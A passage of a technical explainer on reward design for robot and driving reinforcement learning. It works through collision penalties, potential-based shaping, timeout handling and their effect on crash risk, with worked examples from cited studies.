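*From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from simulated driving. Its car, RAMBLE, first imitates an expert and then continues with reinforcement learning. In six junction scenarios, a version without the imitation stage completed 92% to 98% of its routes on average, but its infraction scores were only 0.15 to 0.31, where 1 means no infractions. The scores were 0.50 to 0.84 with both stages and 0.53 to 0.74 with imitation alone, so the good starting policy accounts for most of the difference. The scores reflect other offences, such as running red lights, as well as collisions.

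### A lenient reward with few crashes

The indifference-point method measures how many crashes a reward would allow before parking became the better option. Another objection to it is that an agent has no reason to crash that often if it can reach the goal safely. The self-play driving reward of Cornelisse and colleagues is a good test of this.

In the simulator, up to 64 cars drive at once in scenes taken from recorded traffic, all controlled by the same learned policy. Each car has 9 seconds, or 91 steps, to reach a goal position. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. There is no penalty for each step taken.

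If a collision ended the episode, p* would be 1/1.75, or 57%. But the car carries on after a collision, can still reach its goal, and is penalised again for any further collisions. Without discounting, and assuming the software penalises each contact only once, a car that hits something once and then arrives has a return of 0.25, while a parked car has 0. Driving has a higher return than parking even if every trip includes one collision. The two returns are equal only when the car averages four collisions every three trips.

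The result is closer with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training. A car that takes 50 steps and collides halfway ends up at 0.02, and one that takes 90 steps at −0.07. Either way, the reward is very lenient by the audit's standards.

Yet the trained cars seldom crashed. On 10,000 scenes not seen in training, 99.81% reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The objection is therefore correct. Human drivers reached these goals in those 9 seconds, so a safe route should nearly always exist, and taking it earns 1 instead of 0.25. Most of the remaining collisions are probably failures of learning.

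Other results in the paper support this reading. When the team placed goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, a situation that was rare in training, 10% of the cars collided and only 53.5% arrived. After 15 minutes of extra training on those scenes with the same rewards, all the cars reached their goals.

A lenient collision penalty matters more when the safe option means missing the goal. Cornelisse and colleagues report that cars with distant goals try to squeeze past other cars and through narrow lanes before time runs out, and that these scenes have more collisions. The human drivers in the recordings had no such deadline. A car that is certain to be late if it waits earns nothing by waiting, so the reward gives it a reason to take the gap even at a high risk of collision.

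The cars said to crash "seldom" still crash about once every 30 minutes of driving. Even at a steady 50 km/h, that would be one crash per 25 km, about a thousand times the human rate cited for San Francisco. The paper doesn't report whether a larger penalty would have lowered the rate or stopped the cars from learning.

### Penalties that depend on severity

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) points out that a single collision penalty punishes a minor bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designers set different penalties for different obstacles. One of the rewards in the audit, for example, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else. Others base the penalty on the damage caused, which a simulator can calculate but which is very hard to measure on a real road.

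Speed at impact is easier to measure. LeTS-Drive's penalty is 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. Squaring the speed makes physical sense because a car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed. The next table repeats the audit's calculation for other impact speeds, with all other figures unchanged.

| Speed at impact | Penalty | Break-even distance per collision |
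|---|---|---|
| barely moving | 500 | 0.2 km |
| 1.35 m/s | 2,326 | 1 km |
| 5 m/s | 25,500 | 11.5 km |
| 10 m/s | 100,500 | 45 km |

At 10 m/s, the reward is about 45 times as strict as the audit's main figure for it, but still far more lenient than the estimate for the drunk teenager.

The constant in the formula matters as much as the speed term because it sets the minimum penalty for a crash. In LeTS-Drive, that minimum is 500, while waiting until the time limit incurs a total penalty of 120, so a stationary car gains nothing by nudging into an obstacle to end the episode.

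RAMBLE's reward lacks this protection. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, a collision costs 1 + v, a timeout costs 10, and leaving the lane by more than 3.5 m costs between 20 and 25. All three end the episode. (The paper prints the lane term without a minus sign, so taken literally it would be a reward, but the text calls it a penalty.)

The penalty for leaving the lane is larger than the penalty for any collision below 19 m/s (68 km/h). If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at 5 m/s, the car loses 6 points for hitting them and at least 20 for swerving out of the lane. The timeout penalty is larger than that for any collision below 9 m/s, so a blocked car loses fewer points by driving slowly into the obstacle than by waiting for the timeout.

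The collision penalty is also about as large as the speed reward for a single step. Most of the deterrent must therefore come from the driving reward the car loses when the episode ends, and this loss applies equally to all three endings.

On a set of 26 test routes, RAMBLE hit 0.37 vehicles and 0.04 pedestrians per kilometre. Of the five other systems with collision figures, only one hit more vehicles and none hit more pedestrians. RAMBLE was also the least likely to get stuck and had no timeouts. These results are what we would expect from a reward that penalises waiting more than a slow crash, but they don't prove that the reward caused them, because the systems differ in many other ways and RAMBLE's rate of leaving the road was about average.

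The clearest effect comes from omitting a penalty. RAMBLE's reward has no term for running red lights, and its car ran 1.76 per kilometre, while none of the other five systems ran more than 0.08.

### Clearance and the cliff

A collision penalty also doesn't apply to near misses, as Abouelazm and colleagues note and as in the example of Hao's robot arm in the first section. A larger penalty doesn't necessarily help.

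A larger collision penalty doesn't always move the best path further from a hazard. In the cliff walking example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent has to get from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right. The grid is twelve squares wide and four high, and the ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Moves always work as intended, so the best path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million wouldn't change this path, because an agent following it never falls.

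Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms on this grid. In both cases the agent makes a random move 10% of the time to explore. *Q-learning* updates the value of each move as if the agent will make the best available move next. It therefore learns the values for an agent that has stopped exploring, and it finds the path along the edge. *Sarsa* uses the move the agent actually makes next, random or not, so its values include the occasional fall and it learns a longer path further from the cliff.

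At each square along the edge, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at random. Over ten squares, it falls on more than a fifth of attempts, and the Q-learning agent loses roughly 30 points per trip as a result. A path along the top row needs only four extra moves. Sarsa takes that path and therefore collects more reward during training, although Q-learning's path would be better for an agent that made no random moves.

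Sarsa's extra clearance comes from the agent's random moves, not from the reward. If the agent gradually stops exploring while it continues to learn, Sarsa's path also moves to the edge. A robot that keeps its distance during training may therefore no longer do so by the end.

The size of the penalty matters when the wheels can slip, as real wheels do. Suppose the agent slips off the edge once in every 1,000 steps along it. Ten such steps carry a 1% risk of falling, which lowers the average return by about 1 point when the penalty is 100. Moving one row up adds 2 moves, which lowers the return more, so the best path stays at the edge and the agent falls about once in 100 trips. With a penalty of 1,000, the risk lowers the average return by about 10 points, and the best path moves up a row. The larger penalty has this effect only if the simulator includes slipping, because a robot trained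 without it would learn to stay at the edge whatever the penalty.

The more direct approach is to penalise closeness itself. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty that reflects severity with a continuous penalty for risk. They prefer to measure risk by *time to collision*, the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 10 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has one second left. If the cars are the same distance apart but moving at equal speeds, the gap never closes, so the car behind receives no penalty. That is sensible in steady traffic, but it also lets a car follow dangerously close behind another without penalty until the one in front brakes.

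A penalty for closeness applies on every step, so small deductions can add up to a large total. If a robot needs ten steps to get through a narrow doorway and loses 0.1 on each, the deductions cancel a goal reward of 1, and the robot does just as well by staying outside.

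## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward for progress can make moving in circles the best policy, and a penalty for being close to obstacles can make it better to avoid a doorway than go through it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a form of extra reward that causes neither problem, because it never changes which policy is best.

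The designer first gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*. In navigation this is usually minus the distance to the goal, so it rises as the robot gets closer. Whenever the robot moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it, whatever potential the designer chooses. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this for every task. Another form may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to know something about that task to be sure.

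### Why the extra rewards cancel

Take any path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted back to the start, the extra rewards along it add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁). The second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, and after T steps only the two ends of the sum are left:

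γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the whole ranking of policies survives, including the order of the mediocre ones. (Episodes that end need one more condition, which comes below.)

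The cancellation happens on every individual path, so it doesn't matter how much chance is involved or how much of the room the robot can see.

The shuttling robot in the section on loops received a bonus of 0.1 per metre of progress and lost nothing for retreating, so shuttling a metre short of the goal was worth about 5 at γ = 0.99. If a potential of −0.1 per metre of distance from the goal replaces that bonus, backing away from 1 m to 2 m earns 0.99 × (−0.2) + 0.1 = −0.098, and coming forward again earns 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.2 = 0.101. With discounting, one lap earns about 0.002, and repeating it forever earns 0.1. Driving into the goal earns the same 0.1 in shaping plus the goal reward of 1, so the robot should drive in.

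*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) describes this as a guarantee that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. The lap above does earn 0.002, but leaving the loop earns just as much.

Without discounting, the shaping rewards cancel exactly. Klassen repairs his example of four positions in a row by giving them potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, so going forward and back totals −2, the sum of the two step penalties.

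Wiewiora's main result is that, for a simple learner that stores a value for each action in each state, shaping is equivalent to starting those values at Φ instead of zero. So the potential is a first guess at how good each state is, which experience can correct.

### When an episode ends

If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains and acts as an additional terminal reward that depends on where the robot ended up.

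*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. But with shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The same mistake can make crashing more rewarding than standing still. Suppose a robot earns 1 for arriving and loses 0.25 for a collision, and its potential rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. Ignoring discounting, a robot that crashes nine-tenths of the way to the goal keeps 0.9 in shaping reward and ends up with 0.65, while one that stands still gets 0.

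Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in any state where an episode stops. The crashing robot then loses its accumulated 0.9 on the last step and ends at −0.25, as it would without shaping. Grześ had earlier suggested making the extra reward zero on the last step, but that isn't enough, because the same imbalance could exist one step earlier.

In Klassen's row, the goal keeps a potential of 9. This is harmless because the task has only one ending and no discounting, so every finished episode gains the same 9. That reasoning doesn't apply to a navigation task that can end in either arrival or collision. If software learns the potential from data, the designer has to set the final values to zero explicitly, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because learning won't necessarily make them zero.

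Under the rule, if only the goal earns reward, every finite episode that misses the goal has the same return, so an agent that nearly arrived scores no better than one that never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule to speed up learning, and so gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

A stranger side effect appears in *Reward Machines* (2020), in a task where an agent fetches coffee and fails if it breaks a decoration. The potentials of the unfinished states are negative, so any ending, including failure, raises the potential to zero and earns a bonus. At γ = 0.9, breaking a decoration earns 0.9 or 1.0. This bonus doesn't change the best policy, because the agent would receive the same total over later steps if it didn't break the decoration. Once it has the coffee, for example, it earns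 0.1 on every step for staying where it is, which also adds up to 1.0 after discounting. But early in training the agent hasn't yet learned to expect those later rewards, so the immediate bonus may draw it towards breaking decorations.

Timeouts need more care than goals and collisions. Grześ calls for a potential of zero at timeouts too, and so do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the ordinary potential. The right choice depends on how the training code treats the timeout.

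If the code treats a timeout as a true ending, the potential Φ has to be zero there because nothing comes afterwards. If the code bootstraps, it should keep the ordinary potential. Its value estimate for the next state comes from shaped rewards, so Φ is already subtracted, and setting the potential to zero would count the correction twice. With a potential of −0.5 at the timeout, this mistake would give the robot about 0.5 for running out of time halfway to the goal.

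The error matters most when time limits are short. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's episodes last up to 324 steps with γ at 0.99, so in a full-length episode, discounting back to the start reduces the final potential to 4% of its size.

### Risk tolerance stays the same

This kind of shaping preserves the bad features of a reward as well as the good ones. It adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the return whether the robot arrives, crashes or loops forever, so it doesn't change the differences between those returns or the break-even collision risk p*.

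In the crowd example from the first section, the short route with a 10% collision risk was worth 0.57 and the safe detour 0.48. If the potential at the start is −0.4, shaping raises these values to 0.97 and 0.88, so the best policy still takes the short route. Likewise, if crashing immediately is the best policy under the original reward, it remains the best policy after shaping.

Putting a penalty for closeness into the potential doesn't make the best policy more careful. Suppose Φ is 0.1 lower within half a metre of an obstacle. The robot loses about 0.1 when it enters the zone and gets about 0.1 back when it leaves, so brushing past a pillar adds almost no penalty over the whole trip, and the other shaping rewards offset the small remainder. Hao's penalty for nearness widened the robot arm's clearance because it was not potential-based and changed the best policy. A designer who wants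 a more careful robot has to change the task's reward or limit the risk in some other way.

### Choosing the distance

The theorem holds for any potential but doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state. The best action would then have an average shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. Learning would be unnecessary if the designer already knew these values, but Klassen's slides suggest approximating them.

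Even the ideal potential can fail in practice if the agent's initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko tested it in a 25 by 25 grid where the only reward was at the goal. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0.01 or 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it still hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Estimates that are too high make the agent try every action in every state. If they are too low, almost any action it tries looks better than expected, so it repeats mediocre ones.

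For a robot with reliable controls, no dangers on the way and no step cost, the best achievable return depends only on the number of steps to the goal. This suggests measuring distance along the shortest free path, but many designers use straight-line distance because it needs no map.

Suppose a robot stands against a long wall with the goal 2 m away on the other side, and the only opening is 5 m to the left. On the way to the opening, its straight-line distance to the goal grows from 2 m to about 5.4 m. If the shaping potential uses that distance, the robot loses reward over those five metres and gets it back only after it has gone through. A potential based on path distance gives the robot a steady gain from the first step. Both potentials lead to the same best policy, but an agent learning from short stretches of experience sees a steady loss on the way to the opening if the potential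 uses straight-line distance.

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) showed that a reward based on straight-line distance can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Agents earned 1 for finishing at the goal and otherwise received a penalty equal to their remaining distance from it, mostly at the end of the episode. Reaching the goal still gave the highest score, but in a maze, agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, went to a corridor that was close to the goal in a straight line and stayed there. No agent reached the goal in any of the five training runs.

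This reward isn't exactly potential-based shaping. Without discounting, its totals for failed episodes differ only by a constant from those of a distance potential that isn't set to zero at the timeout. An agent that ends a failed episode close to the goal but behind a wall therefore scores higher than one that ends further away on the correct route.

The same trap can occur without a wall. In another of Trott and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to copy a picture by switching squares on and off, with a penalty for each wrong square. Early in training, switching a square usually made the picture worse, so the agent learned not to switch any.

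Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, makes two attempts from the same start and rewards each for ending far from where the other ended. This pushes the agent away from places where it keeps getting stuck, and all five runs in the maze found the goal. The method needs no map, but in the longest U-shaped mazes it worked well only with a carefully chosen setting.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) compare the two distances more directly in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated drones to fly through dense obstacles using a depth camera. One version used the straight-line distance to the target as its guide, while the other used path distances calculated in advance from a map the drone never saw. The table shows how often each version reached the target in eight new scenes, with 50 flights per scene.

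| Target speed | Straight-line distance | Shortest-path distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 51.75% | 62.25% |
| 5 m/s | 35% | 67.75% |
| 7 m/s | 21.25% | 56.25% |
| 9 m/s | 0% | 43.75% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to local traps such as U-shaped obstacles. This explanation is consistent with Trott and colleagues' maze results, but the same traps were present at 3 m/s, where the gap was only about ten points. A fast drone heading for a dead end probably also has too little room to turn away. The 400 flights at each speed measure how well the trained drones fly, but not how much another round of training might change the result.

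This experiment didn't use the exact form either. The drone's path reward was the reduction in distance on each step, without γ, and the software clipped large values. Leaving out γ makes a large difference for a drone that acts 100 times a second, because even at 9 m/s it covers only 0.09 m per step. If γ were 0.99 and the potential were minus the distance in metres, a drone 60 m from the goal would earn 0.69 for a step towards it, 0.60 for hovering and 0.51 for flying away. These rewards are in the right order, but most of each is unrelated to progress. Müller and Kudenko describe the general problem that small moves in the wrong direction still earn a positive reward when the potential is negative.

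### A controlled comparison with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested both distances in the exact form, changing only the reward. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening divides a 9×9 grid, and the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent can turn or move forward, sees only a window of 7×7 or 5×5 squares, and has no memory.

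The task gives a reward only for reaching the goal, between 0.1 and 1 depending on how quickly the agent gets there. Both potentials start at −1 and rise to zero at the goal, one as the straight-line distance shrinks and the other as the shortest path gets shorter. Another version gives a naive bonus whenever the straight-line distance shrinks but subtracts nothing when it grows.

Each of the 160 runs used PPO for three million training steps, with ten random seeds per condition. The main measure is the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over training. A value of 1 would mean the agent succeeded every time from the beginning. The numbers in brackets show how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

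| Extra reward | LavaCrossing, 7×7 | LavaCrossing, 5×5 | SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | SimpleCrossing, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse) | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Naive progress bonus | 0.00 (10) | not tested | 0.00 (10) | not tested |

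On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line one with both view sizes. It also beat the sparse reward, though the evidence was strong with the smaller view (p = 0.007) and borderline with the larger one (p = 0.0499). Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose these comparisons before running the experiments and corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes the results more credible than a difference picked out afterwards.

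The likely reason is that the sparse agents couldn't find the opening. With the 7×7 view, 61% of their episodes in the first 50,000 steps ended in lava, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts. In 88% of those timeouts, the agent never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening. By the end of training, 6% of episodes with this potential timed out on the near side of the lava, compared with 23% for the straight-line potential.

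The sparse agents also show how randomness can hide loops. They timed out in 22% of episodes when they chose actions with some randomness, as in training, and in 38% when they always took the action they rated highest. All of the timeouts in the second case were loops.

On SimpleCrossing with the larger view, agents trained on the sparse reward alone already did so well that shaping could improve them little. With the smaller view, shaping with the straight-line potential did slightly but clearly worse than no shaping (p = 0.002). So shaping that preserves the best policy can still slow down learning.

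The naive bonus failed in all 20 runs, and nearly every episode ended in a loop, because the reward favoured looping over reaching the goal. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns at most 0.118 per lap. Repeating this forever is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2, while an agent next to the goal would earn only a little over 1 by entering it.

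Khabibullaev and Dandekar also expected shaping to help more when the agent saw less, since the potential contains information about the map that the agent lacks. They measured how many steps agents took from the barrier to the goal and found no such effect. But their estimates were imprecise and that stretch was only 6 to 14 steps long, so they could have missed a modest effect.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to robots. The study is a recent preprint that tested only one algorithm, with one group of settings, on tiny grids. An agent with memory might find the opening without help, which would reduce the advantage of the shortest-path potential. That potential also requires a map of every training environment. A map is easy to get in simulation, but somebody has to make one for a real building.

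### Why more agents died early in training

Shaping made the agents die more often at first. The next table shows the share of LavaCrossing episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Extra reward | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse) | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Naive progress bonus | 7.7% | not tested |

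Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase from the rule about final states. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. If the agent steps into lava there, the episode ends and the potential rises to zero, so the agent earns 0.5 on that step. The best possible step towards the goal earns only about 0.12.

Dying gains the agent nothing over the whole episode. If it stood still at the halfway point instead, it would earn 0.005 on every step, which also adds up to 0.5. Its shaping rewards total 1 from the start whatever it does, so the only effect of dying is that it can no longer earn the reward for reaching the goal. An agent with accurate value estimates would take this into account. An agent early in training has rarely or never reached the goal and hasn't yet learned the value of staying alive, so it treats the 0.5 as a gain.

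The shortest-path potential jumps to zero in the same way, yet it led to fewer deaths. One probable reason is that the straight-line potential also rewards walking up to the lava, because the goal is on the other side. Another is that agents with the shortest-path potential learned the task sooner and so spent fewer of the 500,000 steps as beginners. The paper doesn't separate these effects, and its comparisons of death rates are exploratory. Agents with the naive bonus had the fewest deaths, but only because they spent their time looping.

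Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on squares next to lava. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. The change can't alter the best policy, for the reasons given above. It also makes the jump to zero larger beside the lava, and it lowers the potential at the opening, which the agent has to pass through.

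LavaCrossing has no penalty for dying. A collision penalty larger than the jump would remove the immediate gain from crashing, but the jump can be large. If RUMOR's progress reward of 2.5 per metre were an exact potential, a robot that crashed 10 m from the goal would gain 25 from the jump and lose 15 for the collision, a net gain of 10 on that step.

Adding a constant to the potential, so that it is positive everywhere except at the end of an episode, reverses the sign of the jump. The agent then loses shaping reward when it crashes, but also when it reaches the goal, which makes the goal less attractive early in training. Müller and Kudenko warn that such shifts can draw an agent towards every kind of ending or drive it away from all of them.

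### Loops that nobody has explained

On SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. In those runs, almost every training episode timed out, and the agents looped in every test. The other seven runs ended with success rates of 94% to 100%. No run with the sparse reward failed on this task, so the narrow view and the lack of memory can't fully explain the three failures.

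Judging by the logs, the reward seems to have caused the failures. Timeout episodes in the failed runs had an undiscounted return of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal had 2.11 to 2.14. The excess comes from a small bonus that a negative potential adds on every step, even when the agent only turns or bumps into a wall. This bonus can add up to about 3 over 324 steps, compared with about 0.1 over a successful episode of 20 steps.

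Discounting reverses the order, making a timeout worth about 1.0 and a 20-step success about 1.8. The loop was therefore not the best policy, and these runs failed to learn. An engineer who added up the logged rewards without γ would wrongly conclude that the loop was the best policy.

The per-step bonus might still have misled the learning algorithm. To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end, so that standing still lost a little reward instead of earning some. In the eight runs that learned, timeout episodes now had lower shaping totals than successful ones, as intended. But the bonus can't be the only cause, because two of the ten runs still never learned and looping was about as common as before. The area under the success curve was 0.61, close to the 0.65 of the unshifted version and well below the 0.94 of the sparse reward.

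Chance may also have exaggerated the problem. The difference between the shortest-path potential and the sparse reward on this task was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and the test with the shifted potential was exploratory.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations. The training software rescales rewards according to how much they vary, and shaping changes that scale. Alternatively, part of the network may be unable to estimate values accurately from a small view. Under shaping, the correct value of a state is its original value minus Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, which a 5×5 window often doesn't reveal. Giving that part of the network the path distance directly could test the second explanation, but they have not yet tried this.

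## Choosing what ends an episode and what each step costs

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. To fix that, the designer has to change what ends an episode, the task's reward for each ending, or its rewards and penalties for the steps before the end. Many of these changes reduce one kind of misbehaviour but increase the reward for another.

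### Penalising a timeout

With no step cost, a robot that stands still loses nothing. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty, C_T, if the episode reaches its limit of T steps. Waiting is then worth −γᵀC_T, while an attempt that takes n steps is still worth γⁿ[(1 − p)G − pC]. Setting the two equal and dividing by γⁿ gives a new break-even risk:

p* = (G + γ^(T−n) C_T)/(G + C)

In the next table, G is 1 and both penalties are 9. Without the timeout penalty, p* would be 10%. The spare steps, T − n, are the steps that would remain after the attempt.

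| Spare steps | p* at γ = 0.99 | p* at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 11% | 67% |
| 200 | 22% | 84% |
| 50 | 64% | 96% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If a timeout and a collision carry the same penalty and discounting is slight, taking almost any risk gives a higher expected return than waiting for the timeout. With γ at 0.999 and 50 steps left, a robot at a crowded doorway has a higher expected return if it drives in with a 90% chance of hitting someone than if it lets its time run out.

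The formula compares going now with never going, but a robot that can observe the clock can also wait. Whenever the risk is above 10%, the attempt has a negative value, so discounting makes it worth putting off. Under the best policy, the robot then waits until the last moment when it could still arrive and goes, even at a 99% risk. Waiting does at least give the doorway time to clear.

A designer can offset the timeout penalty C_T by raising the collision penalty C. To keep p* at one collision in N trips, C must be (N − 1)G + Nγ^(T−n)C_T. When discounting is slight, a timeout penalty equal to the goal reward G roughly doubles the collision penalty required.

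The training code also has to treat the penalised timeout as a true ending. Suppose it bootstraps past the timeout instead, the limit is 100 steps, and the robot can't observe the clock. A robot standing still then receives the penalty of 9 on one step in 100, which has the same effect on the value of waiting as a penalty of 0.09 on every step. At γ = 0.99, the learned value of waiting is −9, the same as for an immediate crash, while the correct value at the start of the episode is only about −3.3.

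### Standing still to face the target

*Sight Over Site* (Kuhlmann, Wolfram et al., 2025) uses equal penalties for collisions and timeouts with a four-legged inspection robot. The robot has to find a position from which it can see a given target, without a map. It earns 10 for success and loses 10 for a collision, which ends the episode, or for a timeout after 100 steps. It loses 0.05 on all other steps. Under these rewards alone, standing still for all 100 steps scores about −15 and crashing at once scores −10, so the robot should never wait for the timeout.

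Yet during training the robot often rotated on the spot until time ran out, because another reward term gives up to 0.2 per step for facing the target and subtracts up to 1 for facing away. Turning in full circles would lose about 0.25 per step on average, so the robot presumably swung back and forth around the target's direction.

A robot that faces the target for the whole episode gains a net 0.15 per step, or about 15 in total, and ends with about 5 after the timeout penalty. A successful 2 m trip earns about 15 (10 for success and 5 for progress), while a crash halfway scores −7.5. Ignoring discounting, setting out is therefore better on average only if the collision risk is below about 45%. A competent robot should set out, but a beginner that crashes on most attempts does better by standing still and facing the target. By this calculation, the rotation was a failure of learning, though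 the reward made that failure more likely.

Without the timeout penalty, the agent would have earned about as much by facing the target until time ran out as by making a successful trip.

Kuhlmann and colleagues corrected the behaviour by subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the robot had stayed within about 9 cm of its last three positions. With this penalty, standing still and facing the target scores about −43. They say the penalty was particularly effective at getting the robot out of local minima, but they report no results without it.

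The correction also makes waiting 33 points worse than crashing immediately. This probably mattered little in the tests, where the robot had no reason to wait because nothing moved in the simulated homes and the target was only about 4 m away. With the same penalty, a robot in a crowd would lose points for letting someone pass.

A penalty for standing still has one advantage over a larger step cost. It doesn't penalise long, safe detours, so it doesn't make risky shortcuts more attractive.

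### Whether a collision ends the episode

If the episode continues after a collision, the robot loses only the collision penalty C. If the collision ends the episode, the robot also loses V, the return it could expect from continuing. Ending the episode therefore makes a collision worse when V is positive and less bad when V is negative. If V is below −C, the robot gets a higher return by crashing than by continuing. V depends on how well the robot drives, so it can be negative for a beginner and positive for an expert under the same reward.

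This probably explains the preliminary runs in which Hao's robot arm collided every time. The arm earns 5 for reaching the goal and loses 0.05 plus its distance from the goal in metres on every step. Suppose it starts 0.4 m away and the preliminary runs used the same values. A direct trip of ten steps then earns about 3, hitting the first pillar after two steps loses about 1, and hovering near the start for all 100 steps loses 45. Arriving is best, so Hao was right to call the collapse a failure to learn, but an arm that hasn't yet found the goal loses far less by crashing than by searching.

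In the main experiments, the episode continued after a collision. The pillars were not solid, so the arm could pass through them, losing 0.2 reward for every step inside. Crashing no longer let the arm avoid further penalties, and it learned to reach the goal.

With this fix, a collision could reduce the reward less than a detour. At 0.2 m from the goal, one extra step to get round a pillar loses 0.25, more than the penalty for spending a step inside it. The arm could also now reach the goal through a pillar, so its success rate stayed near 100% even for policies that collided in 80% of episodes. Hao therefore counted only the episodes in which the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar, and called their share the *safe success rate*.

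The software checks only the tip of the arm for collisions, so the elbow could pass through a pillar in an episode counted as "safe". The simulation also lets the arm pass through obstacles, whereas a real pillar would stop or deflect it. The collision rates describe where the arm goes when passing through an obstacle loses very little reward, and Hao makes no claim about safety on a real robot.

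Some simulators make obstacles solid but let the robot slide along them. Kuhlmann and colleagues compared their inspection robot with DD-PPO, an established navigation policy whose training allowed both collisions and sliding. The table shows how often each found a view of the target in homes not used for training.

| Test conditions | DD-PPO | Inspection robot |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions and sliding allowed | 94% | 92% |
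| Collisions allowed, no sliding | 74% | 90% |
| No collisions allowed | 20% | 81% |

DD-PPO did slightly better under the conditions it had trained in, with a success rate of 94%. When collisions counted as failures, its rate fell to 20%, because it often hit walls and slid along them to the target. The comparison between methods is not entirely fair, since DD-PPO had learned to travel to a point and not to look for a viewpoint. But both of its success rates come from the same policy on the same task, so a success rate measured when collisions are allowed is a poor guide to how a robot will perform when it must not touch the walls.

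### Rewarding clearance

Hao's added penalty for closeness applies within 8 cm of a pillar and rises to 1.5 per step at the surface. It increased the arm's clearance about fivefold (see the first section). Hao also tested the trained arms with thicker pillars and tried to get the same effect by raising the collision penalty. The percentages are safe success rates for pillars of three radii, and the arms were trained with pillars of 30 mm radius.

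| Reward | Clearance in training | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 and closeness penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

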